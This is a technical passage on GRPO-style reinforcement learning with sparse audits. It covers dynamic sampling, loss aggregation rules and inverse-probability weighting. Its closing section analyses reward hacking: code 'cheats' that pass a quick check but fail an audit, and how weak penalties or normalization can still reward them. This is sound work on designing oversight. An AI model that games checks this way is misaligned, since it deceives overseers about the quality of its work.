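| 0.01 | 92% | 96% | 99% |
| 0.05 | 66% | 82% | 96% |
| 0.125 | 34% | 60% | 90% |

The last two columns use scores of 1 and 0. Coding the verdicts as +1 and −1, with unaudited completions still at 0, lowers the share of silent groups to the figure in the "no audit" column. A group is also silent if the expert reads all eight completions and gives the same verdict each time, but this almost never happens at these audit rates. With exactly one audit per group, a verdict of "wrong" now gives a weighted reward of −8, so the audited completion gets an advantage of −7 and the others get +1 each. A verdict of "right" gives the same advantages with the signs reversed.

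The fill value still has to lie between the two scores. Entering −1 for unaudited completions would make lone errors silent again.

Neither coding biases the centered update. With scores of 1 and 0, each right verdict lowers the advantages of the other seven completions, which on average gives the wrong ones exactly the negative advantage they should get. The codings differ in noise. Scores of +½ and −½ are as far apart as 1 and 0, so they allow a comparison at the same scale. With one audit per group and $k$ right answers among eight, the squared advantages add up on average to $7k$ with 1 and 0, and to 14 with +½ and −½. Using the negative verdicts therefore reduces noise if more than two of the eight are right, but increases it if only one is.

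A flat guess equal to the prompt's success rate does at least as well as either coding. If one completion in eight is right and the guess is 1/8, the sum is 6.1, compared with 7 and 14. An error then lowers the audited completion's advantage only slightly, which makes sense on a prompt where errors are common. This works only with centered advantages, because dividing by the group's standard deviation keeps only the sign of the difference from the guess.

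### DAPO's dynamic sampling

The best-known response to silent groups is to discard them and sample more. *DAPO* (2025), from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, calls this dynamic sampling. The paper's concern was that as training goes on, the model solves more prompts every time, so fewer groups in each batch contribute anything and the gradient gets noisier. The procedure is as follows:

1. Draw a batch of prompts and sample 16 completions for each.
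2. Score every completion.
3. Discard each group whose completions are all right or all wrong, and put the rest in a buffer.
4. If the buffer holds fewer groups than the batch needs (512 in the experiments), return to step 1.
5. Compute the advantages and update the model.

The experiments trained a 32-billion-parameter model and tested it on AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems, with 32 attempts at each. Plain GRPO scored 30%. A looser upper clip, a token-level loss and two changes to the treatment of overlong completions together raised this to 42%. Dynamic sampling then raised it to 50%, the largest gain from any single step. But the team added the changes one after another and reported one score for each stage, so the eight-point gain shows the effect of dynamic sampling only in combination with the other changes. The gain is equivalent to between two and three problems.

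Dynamic sampling has to generate more completions for each update. In the DAPO experiments, training still reached the same accuracy in less time because it needed fewer updates. Generation time there depended mainly on the longest completions, so extra ones added little time. The overhead can be larger elsewhere. In Bay and Yearick's simulation, dynamic sampling improved performance on the hardest prompts fastest but used 3.5 times as many samples. *Yuan3.0 Flash* (2026) reports that a version designed to sample more efficiently improved training efficiency by 53% over DAPO's version.

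*Logics-STEM* (2026) provides weaker support for filtering. Its training runs tended to collapse early without filters, but the comparison switched off two filters together. One filter removed groups with very high or very low average scores, and the other removed completions that exceeded the length limit.

### What discarding silent groups does to the update

Let $u$ be the update that one group contributes, which is zero if the group is silent, and let $q$ be the chance that a group is not silent. Then

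$$\mathbb{E}[u] = q\,\mathbb{E}[u \mid \text{not silent}] + (1-q)\cdot 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \mathbb{E}[u \mid \text{not silent}] = \frac{\mathbb{E}[u]}{q}$$

If the trainer draws every prompt independently, the average update after filtering is the unfiltered average divided by $q$, so its direction is unchanged. When only groups without an audit have identical rewards, filtering makes the average update 13 times as large at an audit probability of $p = 0.01$, 3 times at 0.05 and 1.5 times at 0.125. AdamW largely cancels a constant factor, so the main benefit of filtering is less noise. At $p = 0.01$, a filtered batch contains as many useful groups as an unfiltered batch 13 times its size.

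The derivation doesn't require every prompt to have the same chance of producing a group with identical rewards. Filtering may remove most groups from very hard prompts, but the removed groups would have contributed nothing.

Wang and colleagues warn in RAGEN-2 that a filtered gradient is generally a biased estimate of the unfiltered one, unless the choice of groups is independent of their gradients. When the groups are drawn independently and the filter drops only those whose rewards are all the same, it just scales the expected gradient by $1/q$. If the filter also drops groups that would have contributed, it changes the gradient's direction. *ReNCE* (2026) drops such groups deliberately, training only on prompts where at least half of the completions are wrong and permanently removing prompts with a success rate above 0.8. DAPO also drops some, though to a lesser extent, because its filter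 checks correctness while its reward also includes a length penalty. If all 16 completions are right but some are too long, their rewards differ and would produce an update, but the filter discards the group.

When the set of prompts is small or fixed, filtering can change the direction of the expected update even if it drops only silent groups. Suppose the training set has two prompts and every batch contains both. Prompt A's group always contributes an update, while prompt B's does so half the time. Without filtering, A's update has twice the total weight of B's. If the trainer drops B's silent groups and averages over the remaining groups, A's update gets full weight whenever B's group is silent, and the ratio becomes 3 to 1. If the trainer keeps resampling B until its group is not silent, the ratio is 1 to 1. Drawing a random prompt for each place in the batch restores the ratio to 2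 to 1.

The resampling problem persists in a large training set. With full right-or-wrong scoring, a prompt with a success rate of 0.02 needs an average of about 6.7 groups to get one with differing rewards, so resampling until one appears gives that prompt about 6.7 times its usual weight. Uniform audits with verdicts of +1 and −1 avoid this because every prompt then has the same chance of producing a group with identical rewards.

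Dividing the loss by the number of tokens in the batch is another exception. Without filtering, that number includes tokens from groups whose rewards are all the same, so long completions in those groups make the update smaller. Filtering removes those tokens from the divisor. Because the divisor varies with the contents of the batch, the average direction of the update can change, although only slightly in large batches.

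Penalty terms matter more because a penalty that keeps the model near a reference copy has a gradient even when all rewards are equal. At an audit probability of 0.01, filtering makes the reward part of the average update 13 times as large but leaves the penalty part unchanged. Multiplying the penalty's coefficient by $1/q$ restores the balance if all prompts are equally likely to be silent. DAPO avoids the issue by leaving the penalty out.

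### How many audits a full batch takes

Filling a batch with useful groups takes expert time as well as computation. At audit probability $p$, a group of eight requires $8p$ audits on average, so each useful group requires an average of $8p/q$ audits. The table gives the expected number of audits for a batch of 512 groups.

| Audit probability | No refilling | Refilled, verdicts +1 and −1 | Refilled, verdicts 1 and 0, success rate 0.1 |
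|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 41 | 530 | 5,100 |
| 0.05 | 205 | 608 | 5,200 |
| 0.125 | 512 | 780 | 5,300 |

When audits are rare, it takes little more than one audit to get a useful group if the verdicts are +1 and −1. It takes about ten if they are 1 and 0, because the expert has to keep reading until they find a right answer.

If the total number of audits is fixed, refilling does not increase the number of useful groups. At $p = 0.01$, it combines the useful groups from about 13 small updates into one larger, less noisy update. This may be worthwhile, but the same expert time then yields only about one-thirteenth as many updates.

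The computation is easier to save because the audit draw doesn't depend on what the model writes. The trainer can make the draw first and generate only the groups that will contain an audit. Otherwise, refilling a batch at $p = 0.01$ requires about 53,000 completions, most of which are neither audited nor used in an update. Refilling could also exceed the sampling limits that some systems set. *ReToolSQL* (2026), which trains a model to write database queries, samples groups for 12 candidate prompts per place in the batch and leaves any unfilled places empty. At an audit probability of 0.01, only about one group in 13 has an audit, so some places would usually stay empty.

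Drawing the audit sample first doesn't work with verdicts of 1 and 0, because whether a group has identical rewards then also depends on what the expert finds. It also doesn't suit a proxy reward, which can produce an update without any audit. Auditing whole groups would leave even more groups unaudited for the same number of audits, but each audited group would allow a full comparison of its completions.

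### Are the remaining groups biased?

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased*, argue that the groups that are not silent give misleading advantages. They define a completion's true advantage as its reward minus the model's success rate on the prompt, $r_i - s$. GRPO does not know $s$ and subtracts the group's mean instead. In groups that contain both right and wrong answers, that mean is on average

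$$\frac{s - s^K}{1 - s^K - (1-s)^K}$$

which is above $s$ on hard prompts ($s < 0.5$) and below it on easy ones. Advantages are therefore too low on hard prompts and too high on easy ones. For a success rate of 0.1 and groups of eight, the mean averages 0.176, so advantages are 0.076 too low.

A group of two completions produces an update only when one is right and the other is wrong, and its mean reward is then 0.5. If the prompt's success rate is 0.1, the right answer gets an advantage of +0.5 instead of its true +0.9, and the wrong one gets −0.5 instead of −0.1. Both are 0.4 too low. With a success rate of 0.9, both would be 0.4 too high.

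This is compatible with the earlier result that centered advantages are unbiased up to a constant factor, because silent groups have errors too:

| Group | Chance | Group mean | Error in each advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both wrong | 81% | 0 | +0.1 |
| One right | 18% | 0.5 | −0.4 |
| Both right | 1% | 1 | −0.9 |
| Average | | 0.1 | 0 |

In a group with two wrong answers, each gets an advantage of zero instead of −0.1. The errors cancel across all groups, and Yang and colleagues state in their proof that the unconditional error is zero.

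Training depends on the average update. Let $d_+$ and $d_-$ now stand for the expected gradient directions of right and wrong completions. The true gradient of the success rate is $s(1-s)(d_+ - d_-)$, or $0.09\,(d_+ - d_-)$ here. A mixed group of two contributes $\tfrac{1}{2}(0.5\,d_+ - 0.5\,d_-)$ and occurs 18% of the time, so its average contribution is $0.045\,(d_+ - d_-)$. This is exactly half the true gradient, matching the factor $(K-1)/K$ at $K=2$. The fraction is also half at a success rate of 0.9, so centered GRPO does not underweight hard prompts relative to easy ones. The theorem is correct about individual advantages in the groups that remain, but it does not show that training moves in the wrong direction.

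Gan, Li and colleagues (2026) make a similar argument against dynamic sampling in *Learning from Hard Prompts*. For groups of eight and a success rate of 0.1, they show that filtering multiplies the average advantage of a wrong answer by 1.92 but barely changes that of a right one. They conclude that the model learns to avoid the errors it has made rather than to repeat its rare successes. But the filter also discards 48% of the wrong answers, and 0.52 × 1.92 is about 1, so the total negative weight on wrong answers stays the same. Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026) show in *Unveiling Implicit Advantage Symmetry* that the right and wrong answers in any one group also carry equal total weight.

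### Reweighting by difficulty

Both criticisms led to methods that give more weight to rare right answers. Yang and colleagues call theirs history-aware adaptive difficulty weighting. It keeps a running estimate $C$ of the model's accuracy over recent batches and computes the distance between $C$ and the group's accuracy, $M = |\mathrm{mean}(r) - C|$. When the group's accuracy is below $C$, the method multiplies the advantages of right answers by $\lambda e^{M}$ and those of wrong answers by $\lambda e^{-M}$. When the group's accuracy is above $C$, it swaps the two factors. The constant $\lambda$ is the same for all groups and worked best at 1.3 to 1.5.

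Suppose one completion in eight is right and the running accuracy is 0.6, so that $M = 0.475$. Leaving $\lambda$ aside, the right answer's centered advantage rises from 0.875 to 1.41 and each wrong answer's goes from −0.125 to −0.078. In the one-parameter model used earlier, with a success rate of 1/8, this makes the expected update 48% larger. A group with seven right answers also gets a larger update, by 25% at a success rate of 7/8, because its single error counts for more. The method therefore seems mainly to give extra weight to prompts whose difficulty is far from the current average, much as dividing by the standard deviation does.

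That extra weight may still help. With a 4-billion-parameter model, the method raised GRPO's average over five mathematics benchmarks from 46.5 to 48.7, and with an 8-billion-parameter model from 49.6 to 52.5. Five repeated runs of the smaller model showed gains of 1.4 to 3.2 points on every benchmark, well beyond the variation between runs. Doubling the group size to 16 without the method brought the average to only 47.0. When both versions generated the same total number of tokens, the gain was 1.5 points.

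These gains do not show that correcting a bias caused them, and the direct evidence for the bias is also thin. Yang and colleagues took 50 problems from the MATH dataset on which one of eight answers was right, then sampled 128 answers to each. The success rate in these larger samples was below one eighth on 24 problems, so the group's mean was too high for about half of them. In a second dataset, it was too high for 15 of 50 problems.

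Gan and colleagues double the advantages of right answers in groups where fewer than half are right. They report average accuracy about 5% higher than the best competing method on seven mathematics benchmarks, for both a 4-billion- and an 8-billion-parameter model. Yu and colleagues instead multiplied the advantages of right answers by ten on all prompts. The model's answers became less varied, and performance did not improve. Dividing those advantages by ten worked better than standard GRPO at first, especially when the model had many attempts at each problem, but training could become unstable later. Giving right answers extra weight therefore does not reliably improve performance by itself, and the effect seems to depend on the size of the increase and on which prompts receive it.

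Difficulty weighting is poorly suited to sparse audits. If the expert marks only one completion in a group right or wrong, the group's measured accuracy is 0 or 1 however hard the prompt is, so the weight would mostly depend on which completion the expert happened to read. The method is also sensitive to scoring errors. When Yang and colleagues reversed some of the rewards on hard prompts, its advantage over GRPO fell from 2.2 points to 0.6.

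## Averaging the loss over tokens, over sequences or by a constant

After each completion is assigned an advantage, the trainer must combine the losses of completions that differ in length. A 2,000-token answer has ten times as many per-token losses as a 200-token one, and the aggregation rule determines how much weight each answer gets. This choice matters more than usual when audits are sparse, because one audited completion can provide nearly all of a group's signal.

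### The three rules

Each rule gives every token of completion $i$ a weight, which multiplies the completion's advantage. In the table, $L_i$ is the completion's length in tokens and $M$ is a fixed number, such as the maximum completion length the trainer allows.

| Rule | Weight of each token | Weight of the whole completion |
|---|---|---|
| Sequence averaging (GRPO) | $1/(K L_i)$ | $1/K$ |
| Token averaging (DAPO) | $1/\sum_j L_j$ | $L_i/\sum_j L_j$ |
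| Constant divisor (Dr. GRPO) | $1/(KM)$ | $L_i/(KM)$ |

DAPO's formula divides the summed loss by the number of tokens in one group, but some code divides by the number in the whole batch, or in the part of the batch on one device. *Gazal-R1* (2025), a report on a medical reasoning model, notes that using the per-device total makes the weights in the loss shift slightly with the size of the local batch.

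### The objective behind each rule

The log-probability of a completion is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. The policy gradient multiplies that sum by the advantage, so apart from the advantage, every token of every completion should have the same weight. Of the three ways to average the loss, only dividing by a constant guarantees this.

Sequence averaging follows the gradient of a different objective. Let $b$ be the model's average reward on the prompt. With centered advantages, the average update over all the completions the model might write is, up to the usual factor of $(K-1)/K$,

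$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\frac{r-b}{L}\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\Big] = \nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}\Big[\frac{r-b}{L}\Big]$$

with $b$ held at its current value on the right-hand side. The model therefore trains as if a completion's reward were $(r-b)/L$. Suppose it solves a prompt half the time. A right answer is then worth +0.0025 at 200 tokens and +0.00025 at 2,000, while a wrong answer is worth −0.0025 at 200 tokens and −0.00025 at 2,000. Right answers gain by being short and wrong ones by being long. Liu and colleagues call this the response-level length bias.

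These two pressures do not necessarily change the average length. If right and wrong answers have the same distribution of lengths, and the model can only lengthen both together, the average of $(r-b)/L$ is zero at every length and the pressures cancel. Wrong answers grow only if the model can lengthen them separately, for example by rambling once it has lost track of a problem. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) also considers the bias minor in GRPO, because right and wrong answers contribute about equally to each update. It reports a larger effect in GSPO, a variant that clips whole completions instead of single tokens. Clipping removes far more tokens in GSPO, so right answers dominate the update and completions get shorter.

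Token averaging within a group gives all of the group's tokens the same weight, so for any one group the update has the same direction as with a constant divisor. But the weight differs between groups. A token in a group of 4,000 tokens gets five times the weight of a token in a group of 20,000, so prompts with short answers count for more. Dividing by the total number of tokens in a large batch instead removes nearly all of this difference, though the divisor still grows as completions get longer during training.

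### The experiments of 2025 and a later test

Liu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on competition problems with GRPO and with Dr. GRPO. Completions got longer under both methods as the reward rose. They kept getting longer under GRPO after the reward's rise had slowed, but grew much less under Dr. GRPO. Wrong answers on five benchmarks were also substantially shorter with Dr. GRPO, at similar accuracy. The difference in length also appeared with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model.

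Dr. GRPO also drops the division by the group's standard deviation, so these runs cannot show which change shortened the answers. In the Countdown runs of Park and colleagues, that division caused a similar growth in length. Liu and colleagues also compared DeepSeek-R1-Zero with its base model on 500 problems. After training, the average length of right answers had grown from 621 to 4,965 characters and that of wrong answers from 1,039 to 8,206, about eightfold in both cases. The length bias should favor shorter right answers, so although it may have contributed to the growth, something else must have lengthened the right answers.

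The division by length is older than GRPO. Liu and colleagues found it in all five open-source PPO implementations they checked, even though PPO's formula does not contain it. They suspect it is a habit from pretraining, where every example fills a context of the same length, so dividing by length means dividing by a constant.

*DAPO* argues that under sequence averaging, the model learns too little from each step of a long, good answer, and the penalty on a long, bad one is too weak to stop gibberish and repetition. Switching to token averaging raised the score on AIME 2024 from 41% to 42%, about a third of a problem on a 30-problem test. The DAPO team valued the change mainly for stability, because without it completion length and the randomness of the model's word choice both rose in an unhealthy way.

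A later experiment isolates the aggregation rule better. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota, 2026) compares sequence averaging with token averaging, dividing by the group's standard deviation in both cases. On a 1.7-billion-parameter base model, sequence averaging was unstable, and wrong answers became much longer than right ones. On a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had already learned to reason at length from a stronger model, both rules were stable.

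Nohara and colleagues attribute the difference to how much lengths vary among completions of the same prompt. The standard deviation of length was 1.10 times the mean for the base model and 0.45 times the mean for the other model. Widely varying lengths make the weights $1/L_i$ vary widely too. This is the clearest evidence that sequence averaging can by itself let wrong answers grow longer, although it comes from one model.

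Longer answers are not always worse, so we cannot infer a rule's effect on accuracy from its effect on length. Nohara and colleagues found that accuracy often peaked at an intermediate length. A 4-billion-parameter model scored 24.7% on AIME 2024 with a length penalty, when its answers were about 6,600 tokens long, and 19.5% without the penalty, when they were over 12,000.

Practitioners still disagree about which rule causes the length bias. *What Broke & Why* attributes it to token averaging and recommends sequence averaging instead. It argues that a long wrong answer spreads its penalty thinly over many tokens, but that happens under sequence averaging. Token averaging gives each token of a long wrong answer the same penalty as each token of a short one. The book correctly states that a long completion has more total influence under token averaging, as it does in the policy gradient.

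### One audited completion, short or long

Suppose seven completions in a group have 500 tokens each and the eighth, which the expert audits, has either 200 or 2,000. The table shows the weight of each token in the audited completion, with $M$ set to 2,000.

| Rule | Audited completion has 200 tokens | Audited completion has 2,000 tokens | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence averaging | 1/1,600 | 1/16,000 | 10 |
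| Token averaging within the group | 1/3,700 | 1/5,500 | 1.49 |
| Constant divisor | 1/16,000 | 1/16,000 | 1 |

Under sequence averaging, the same verdict has ten times as much effect on each token of the short answer as on each token of the long one, which probably also takes the expert far longer to read. Token averaging reduces this ratio to 1.49, and averaging over a large batch brings it close to 1. In a batch of 512 such groups, the extra 1,800 tokens change the total token count by less than 0.1%.

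Sequence averaging also affects tokens that the completions share. Fontana, Simoni and colleagues (2026) point out in *On the Hidden Objective Biases of Group-based Reinforcement Learning* that when several completions begin with the same tokens, those tokens have the same gradient in each completion. The update to the shared opening is then proportional to the sum of the completions' weighted advantages. If all eight completions share the opening, comparing them gives no information about whether the opening is good. The weighted sum is zero when the weights are equal, because the advantages in a group sum to zero, but it is usually nonzero when the weights are $1/(K L_i)$.

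A single audit can make this effect large. With scores of 1 and 0, zero fill and inverse-probability weighting, a verdict of "right" gives the audited completion an advantage of +7 and the others −1 each. If the audited completion has 200 tokens, the net weight on the shared opening is

$$\frac{1}{8}\Big(\frac{7}{200} - \frac{7}{500}\Big) = +0.0026$$

If the approved answer has 2,000 tokens, the net weight is −0.0013, so the update makes its opening words less likely even though the expert approved it. Fontana and colleagues argue that in ordinary training this mechanism biases the model toward short answers, because short completions with positive advantages dominate the update to the opening tokens.

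### Divisors that depend on the audit draw

If the trainer counts every completion, the length weights do not depend on which completions are audited, so with centered advantages the update is an unbiased estimate of the full-audit update under all three rules. But sequence averaging favors short right answers and long wrong ones even when every completion is audited, so only a different aggregation rule can remove that preference, and auditing more completions cannot.

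A separate problem arises if a trainer masks unaudited completions out of the loss and counts only the remaining tokens. With one audit per group, token averaging within the group then divides by the length of the audited completion. Each token in that completion gets a weight of 1/200 if the completion has 200 tokens and 1/2,000 if it has 2,000, the same tenfold ratio as under sequence averaging.

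Dropping whole groups has a similar effect if the divisor is the number of tokens left in the batch. Suppose a batch contains one group of 4,000 tokens and one of 16,000, each group has an audit half the time, and the trainer drops any group without one. When the short group has an audit, each of its tokens has a weight of 1/4,000 if the trainer drops the long group and 1/20,000 if it keeps it, for an average of 0.00015. When the long group has an audit, the weights are 1/16,000 and 1/20,000, for an average of 0.000056. The average weights differ by a factor of 2.7, whereas all tokens would have equal weight without filtering. A large batch reduces the distortion, but at an audit probability of 0.01, only about 40 of 512 groups contain an audit and remain in the batch.

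Counting groups instead of tokens avoids this distortion. The survey by Wang and colleagues describes GPG, a method that multiplies the loss by the number of groups in the batch divided by the number that are not silent. This factor also depends on the draw, but it counts long and short groups equally. If every group has the same chance of being silent, the average update keeps its direction.

With a constant divisor, whether masking unaudited completions does harm depends on the fill rule. If they all get the same fill value, the advantage of each depends only on the other completions, so its contribution to the update averages to zero over the completions the model might write. Masking it therefore preserves the policy gradient on average. But masking can bias the update for a given group over the audit draw, and these errors cancel only over many groups. In the group of eight with scores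 from 0.9 to 0.1, masking with zero fill gives the worst completion an average advantage of +0.09 instead of −0.4.

Masking the unaudited completions biases the reward when a proxy is used. The difference estimator gives an audited completion the reward $q + (s-q)/p$, which subtracts a large multiple of the proxy score $q$. The unaudited completions would add this back on average, but masking removes them. With one audit in eight, the audited reward is $8s - 7q$, and since only one completion in eight counts, the model trains on $s - \tfrac{7}{8}q$ on average. A perfect proxy would leave only an eighth of the signal, and an imperfect one would lead the model to seek out answers that the proxy underrates.

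Masking by length can also backfire. Nohara and colleagues tried to shorten answers by sampling 16 completions per prompt and training only on the eight shortest, but the answers got longer. They suggest that the mask excluded long wrong answers from training, so the model was not discouraged from producing them. An expert who skips long completions to save time would exclude long wrong answers in the same way.

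Masking truncated completions raised DAPO's score from 30% to 36%, but in a Countdown experiment in *VL Norm* (He, Luo and colleagues, 2025), it did not help and produced the longest completions of the methods compared.

### The objection that long completions add noise

The main argument against a constant divisor is that long completions then supply most of the gradient's noise. He and colleagues reason that a completion's gradient is a sum over its tokens, so if each token adds about the same amount of independent noise, the variance of the sum is proportional to the completion's length. They checked this on a math problem with 128 sampled answers, and squared deviations from the mean gradient grew roughly in proportion to length. Shen and colleagues also describe Dr. GRPO as reducing bias in exchange for more variance.

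He and colleagues then look for the least noisy weights. Let $x_i$ be the weight of completion $i$'s summed gradient and $V$ the variance per token. The variance of the update is $V\sum_i L_i x_i^2$. Minimizing it while holding the sum of the weights at $1/M$ gives

$$x_i = \frac{1}{M}\cdot\frac{1/L_i}{\sum_j 1/L_j}$$

They call the method VL Norm and describe it as both unbiased and minimum-variance. Within a group, however, these weights have the same proportions as GRPO's, so a token in a 200-token answer counts ten times as much as one in a 2,000-token answer. The proof of unbiasedness assumes that each completion's gradient has the same expected value whatever its length. But the model samples length along with content, and a short answer's gradient makes short answers more likely. VL Norm therefore keeps the length bias, although it does stop the group's total weight from shrinking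 as answers get longer.

The experiments are more useful than the proof because they separate Dr. GRPO's two changes. The table gives accuracy in percent at the best checkpoint for models with 3 and 7 billion parameters.

| Rule | Countdown, 3B | Countdown, 7B | Math, 3B | Math, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence averaging | 81.1 | 82.7 | 50.9 | 57.3 |
| Token averaging | 80.0 | 80.4 | 50.5 | 57.8 |
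| Constant divisor | 78.1 | 79.0 | 50.2 | 57.6 |
| Constant divisor, no division by standard deviation | 75.5 | 80.9 | 50.6 | 57.9 |
| VL Norm | 84.7 | 82.1 | 50.6 | 59.0 |

Replacing sequence averaging with a constant changed accuracy on math by less than a point, but lowered it by 3 to 4 points on Countdown. He and colleagues explain that models often ran past the length limit on Countdown, and those long completions dominated the gradient. Also removing the division by the standard deviation lowered Countdown accuracy for one model and raised it for the other.

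A weighted audit makes the noise objection stronger. In the example where the audited completion has 2,000 tokens, that completion has an advantage of +7 and the others have −1. Noise variance grows with the square of the advantage, so under a constant divisor the audited completion supplies about 97% of the group's noise. But sequence averaging doesn't equalize the noise between audits, because it divides the variance by the square of the length, which makes an audited answer of 200 tokens ten times as noisy as one of 2,000. A trainer worried about runaway completions could instead keep the constant divisor and lower the length limit, which bounds the noise without rewarding wrong answers for being long.

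*λ-GRPO* (2025) learns the weighting during training, through a parameter that favors long completions when positive and short ones when negative. It reports consistent gains over the fixed rules on math benchmarks. With one verdict per group, the parameter would have little reliable signal to learn from.

### Balanced Aggregation

Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Balanced Aggregation*, object to both common averages. They say sequence averaging has a "sequence equal-weighting bias", because each completion counts equally however many tokens it has. They call the problem with token averaging "sign-length coupling". If four right answers have 500 tokens each and four wrong ones have 1,000 each, the wrong answers get two thirds of the weight because they hold two thirds of the tokens.

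This coupling is a bias only if the standard is an even balance between right and wrong answers. Dividing by a constant also produces it, as does the exact policy gradient, because a longer answer has more token gradients to sum. Huang and colleagues' argument for removing it is therefore about stability.

Their method averages over tokens separately among completions with positive advantages and among those with negative ones. It then combines the two averages in proportion to the number of completions on each side. With $k$ positive completions out of $K$, a token has a weight of

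$$\frac{k}{K}\cdot\frac{1}{N_+} \ \text{ on the positive side,} \qquad \frac{K-k}{K}\cdot\frac{1}{N_-} \ \text{ on the negative side}$$

where $N_+$ and $N_-$ are the numbers of tokens on each side. All tokens on the same side count equally, and length no longer shifts the balance between the sides. For graded rewards, the method replaces the counts with sums of advantages.

Huang and colleagues trained two models, with 7 billion and 1.7 billion parameters, on two sets of math problems for 500 steps, using groups of 16 completions. The table gives peak and final accuracy in percent, averaged over six benchmarks.

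| Training set and model | Sequence averaging | Token averaging | Balanced Aggregation |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAPO-17k, 7B | 35.8 / 34.5 | 36.0 / 33.6 | 36.3 / 34.2 |
| DAPO-17k, 1.7B | 49.5 / 44.8 | 48.8 / 43.6 | 49.3 / 47.0 |
| Polaris, 7B | 34.1 / 31.7 | 35.4 / 32.9 | 34.2 / 33.2 |
| Polaris, 1.7B | 48.1 / 46.1 | 48.4 / 43.5 | 48.8 / 46.4 |

Balanced Aggregation had the highest final accuracy in three of the four settings, by only 0.3 points in two of them and by 2.1 points in the third. Token averaging had the lowest accuracy in both settings with the smaller model. Huang and colleagues explain that the smaller model's wrong answers were much longer than its right ones, which hurts token averaging, while the larger model's answers varied more in length, which hurts sequence averaging. Nohara and colleagues saw instability when lengths varied widely, which fits this explanation, but two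 models are too few to establish a rule.

They also observed that the training loss drifted far above zero with token averaging and stayed near zero with the other two methods. This is weak evidence of harm, because at the first update after sampling the token-averaged loss is $-\sum_i L_i A_i / \sum_j L_j$, which is positive whenever wrong answers are longer. In the example with 500 and 1,000 tokens, and normalized advantages of +1 and −1, it is +0.33 regardless of how good the update is. Fontana and colleagues warn against using the loss of GRPO-style methods to monitor progress at all.

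Balanced Aggregation does not remove the effect of length when the expert audits only one completion. If the expert approves that completion and the other seven have the fill value, it is the only one with a positive advantage. Its tokens get a weight of $1/(K L_i)$, as in sequence averaging, so each token again gets ten times as much weight in a 200-token completion as in a 2,000-token one. The version for graded rewards gives the same weight.

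### Setting the constant

Liu and colleagues set $M$ to a constant such as the generation limit, and note that other constants also work but change the size of the gradients. AdamW cancels this change if the loss has no penalty term and the small number AdamW adds to its divisor is negligible. Fontana and colleagues prove this for rescaled rewards.

The second condition can fail when $M$ is very large. If completions average 500 tokens and $M$ is 20,000, gradients are 40 times smaller than with token averaging. AdamW's added number is $10^{-8}$ by default in PyTorch, but some reinforcement-learning code uses $10^{-5}$, which could shrink the updates when gradients are this small. Setting $M$ near the typical completion length at the start of training and keeping it fixed avoids the problem.

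AdamW also uses momentum, a running average of past gradients. Fontana and colleagues prove that when a trainer makes several updates on the same completions, momentum can keep moving the weights after clipping has cut off the gradient. In a weighted audit, one large advantage can start this, whatever the value of $M$. Making only one update per batch prevents it, because the trainer then draws new completions before the next step.

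## Correcting for the audit probability and choosing which completions to audit

A trainer can apply inverse-probability weighting to the rewards before computing advantages, or to the advantages themselves. Weighting the rewards gives an unbiased update only with centered advantages. Weighting the advantages keeps the update unbiased even when the trainer divides by the group's standard deviation, but the trainer must audit whole groups. In the closest experimental comparison, both methods produced a less accurate model than a biased design with less noise.

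### Weighting the rewards

Suppose a quick check gives a reward of $a$ to every answer that passes and $b$ to every answer that fails, and a strong check audits some of the answers that pass. A cheat is an answer that passes the quick check but fails the strong one. If cheat $i$ is audited with probability $p_i$ and gets the reward $c_i$ when caught, audits change its reward by $p_i(c_i - a)$ on average. Li and colleagues prove that with centered advantages, the expected update depends on the audit plan only through this product. Raising the audit probability while shrinking the correction $c_i - a$ in proportion therefore leaves the expected update unchanged.

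The product also shows when a fixed penalty is too weak. In the LeetCode programming task, a pass receives 3.5 and an ordinary failure 0.5. If a third of passes are audited and a caught cheat receives −2.5, the expected update is the same as if every cheat received 3.5 − 0.33 × 6 = 1.52. That is well above 0.5, so the update still favors cheating over failing. A caught cheat would have to receive less than about −5.6 to bring the average below 0.5. Inverse-probability weighting makes this adjustment automatically. It gives a caught cheat 3.5 − 6/0.33, or about −14.7, which brings the average to −2.5.

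None of this holds once the trainer divides by the group's standard deviation.

### Weighting the advantages

The alternative is to finish the division first and apply the weight afterward. Li and colleagues credit this rule to an October 2026 blog post by Nazmus Sakib and colleagues on auditing coding agents. It works as follows:

1. Compute the group's normalized advantages from the proxy rewards.
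2. With probability $q$, audit the whole group and compute its normalized advantages again from the corrected rewards.
3. If the group was audited, add the difference between the two, divided by $q$, to the first set. Otherwise keep the first set.

In symbols, with $Z$ equal to 1 for an audited group and 0 for any other,

$$\hat A_i = A_i^{\text{proxy}} + \frac{Z}{q}\big(A_i^{\text{full}} - A_i^{\text{proxy}}\big)$$

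This is the difference estimator again, with advantages in place of rewards. Both sets of advantages are fixed before the audit draw, and $Z/q$ averages to 1, so the estimate averages to $A_i^{\text{full}}$. The division is still nonlinear in the rewards, but its result no longer depends on which completions are audited.

The earlier group from the arithmetic puzzle Countdown-Code has four cheats at 1.2 and four honest failures at 0.2, but now we audit it as a whole with probability 0.28. The table gives a cheat's advantage under each method. A failure's advantage is the same number with the opposite sign.

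| Method | Group not audited (72%) | Group audited (28%) | Average | Full audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted rewards, centered | +0.50 | −3.07 | −0.50 | −0.50 |
| Weighted rewards, normalized | +0.94 | −0.94 | +0.41 | −0.94 |
| Weighted advantages, normalized | +0.94 | −5.75 | −0.94 | −0.94 |

In the middle row, weighting lowers a caught cheat's reward from −0.8 to −5.94, but its advantage after the division is −0.94 with or without the weighting. The cheats therefore still have a positive average advantage. In the last row, the weight is applied after the division, so the division doesn't cancel it.

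Normalizing the corrected advantages again would undo the correction. Dividing them by their standard deviation would turn −5.75 back into −0.94 and the average back into +0.41, so Li and colleagues switched off their training library's own normalization. Subtracting the mean again does no harm, because the corrected advantages already sum to zero.

Neither method makes the whole training procedure unbiased. Wang points out that clipping and repeated updates on the same completions bias PPO-style training even when every reward is exact.

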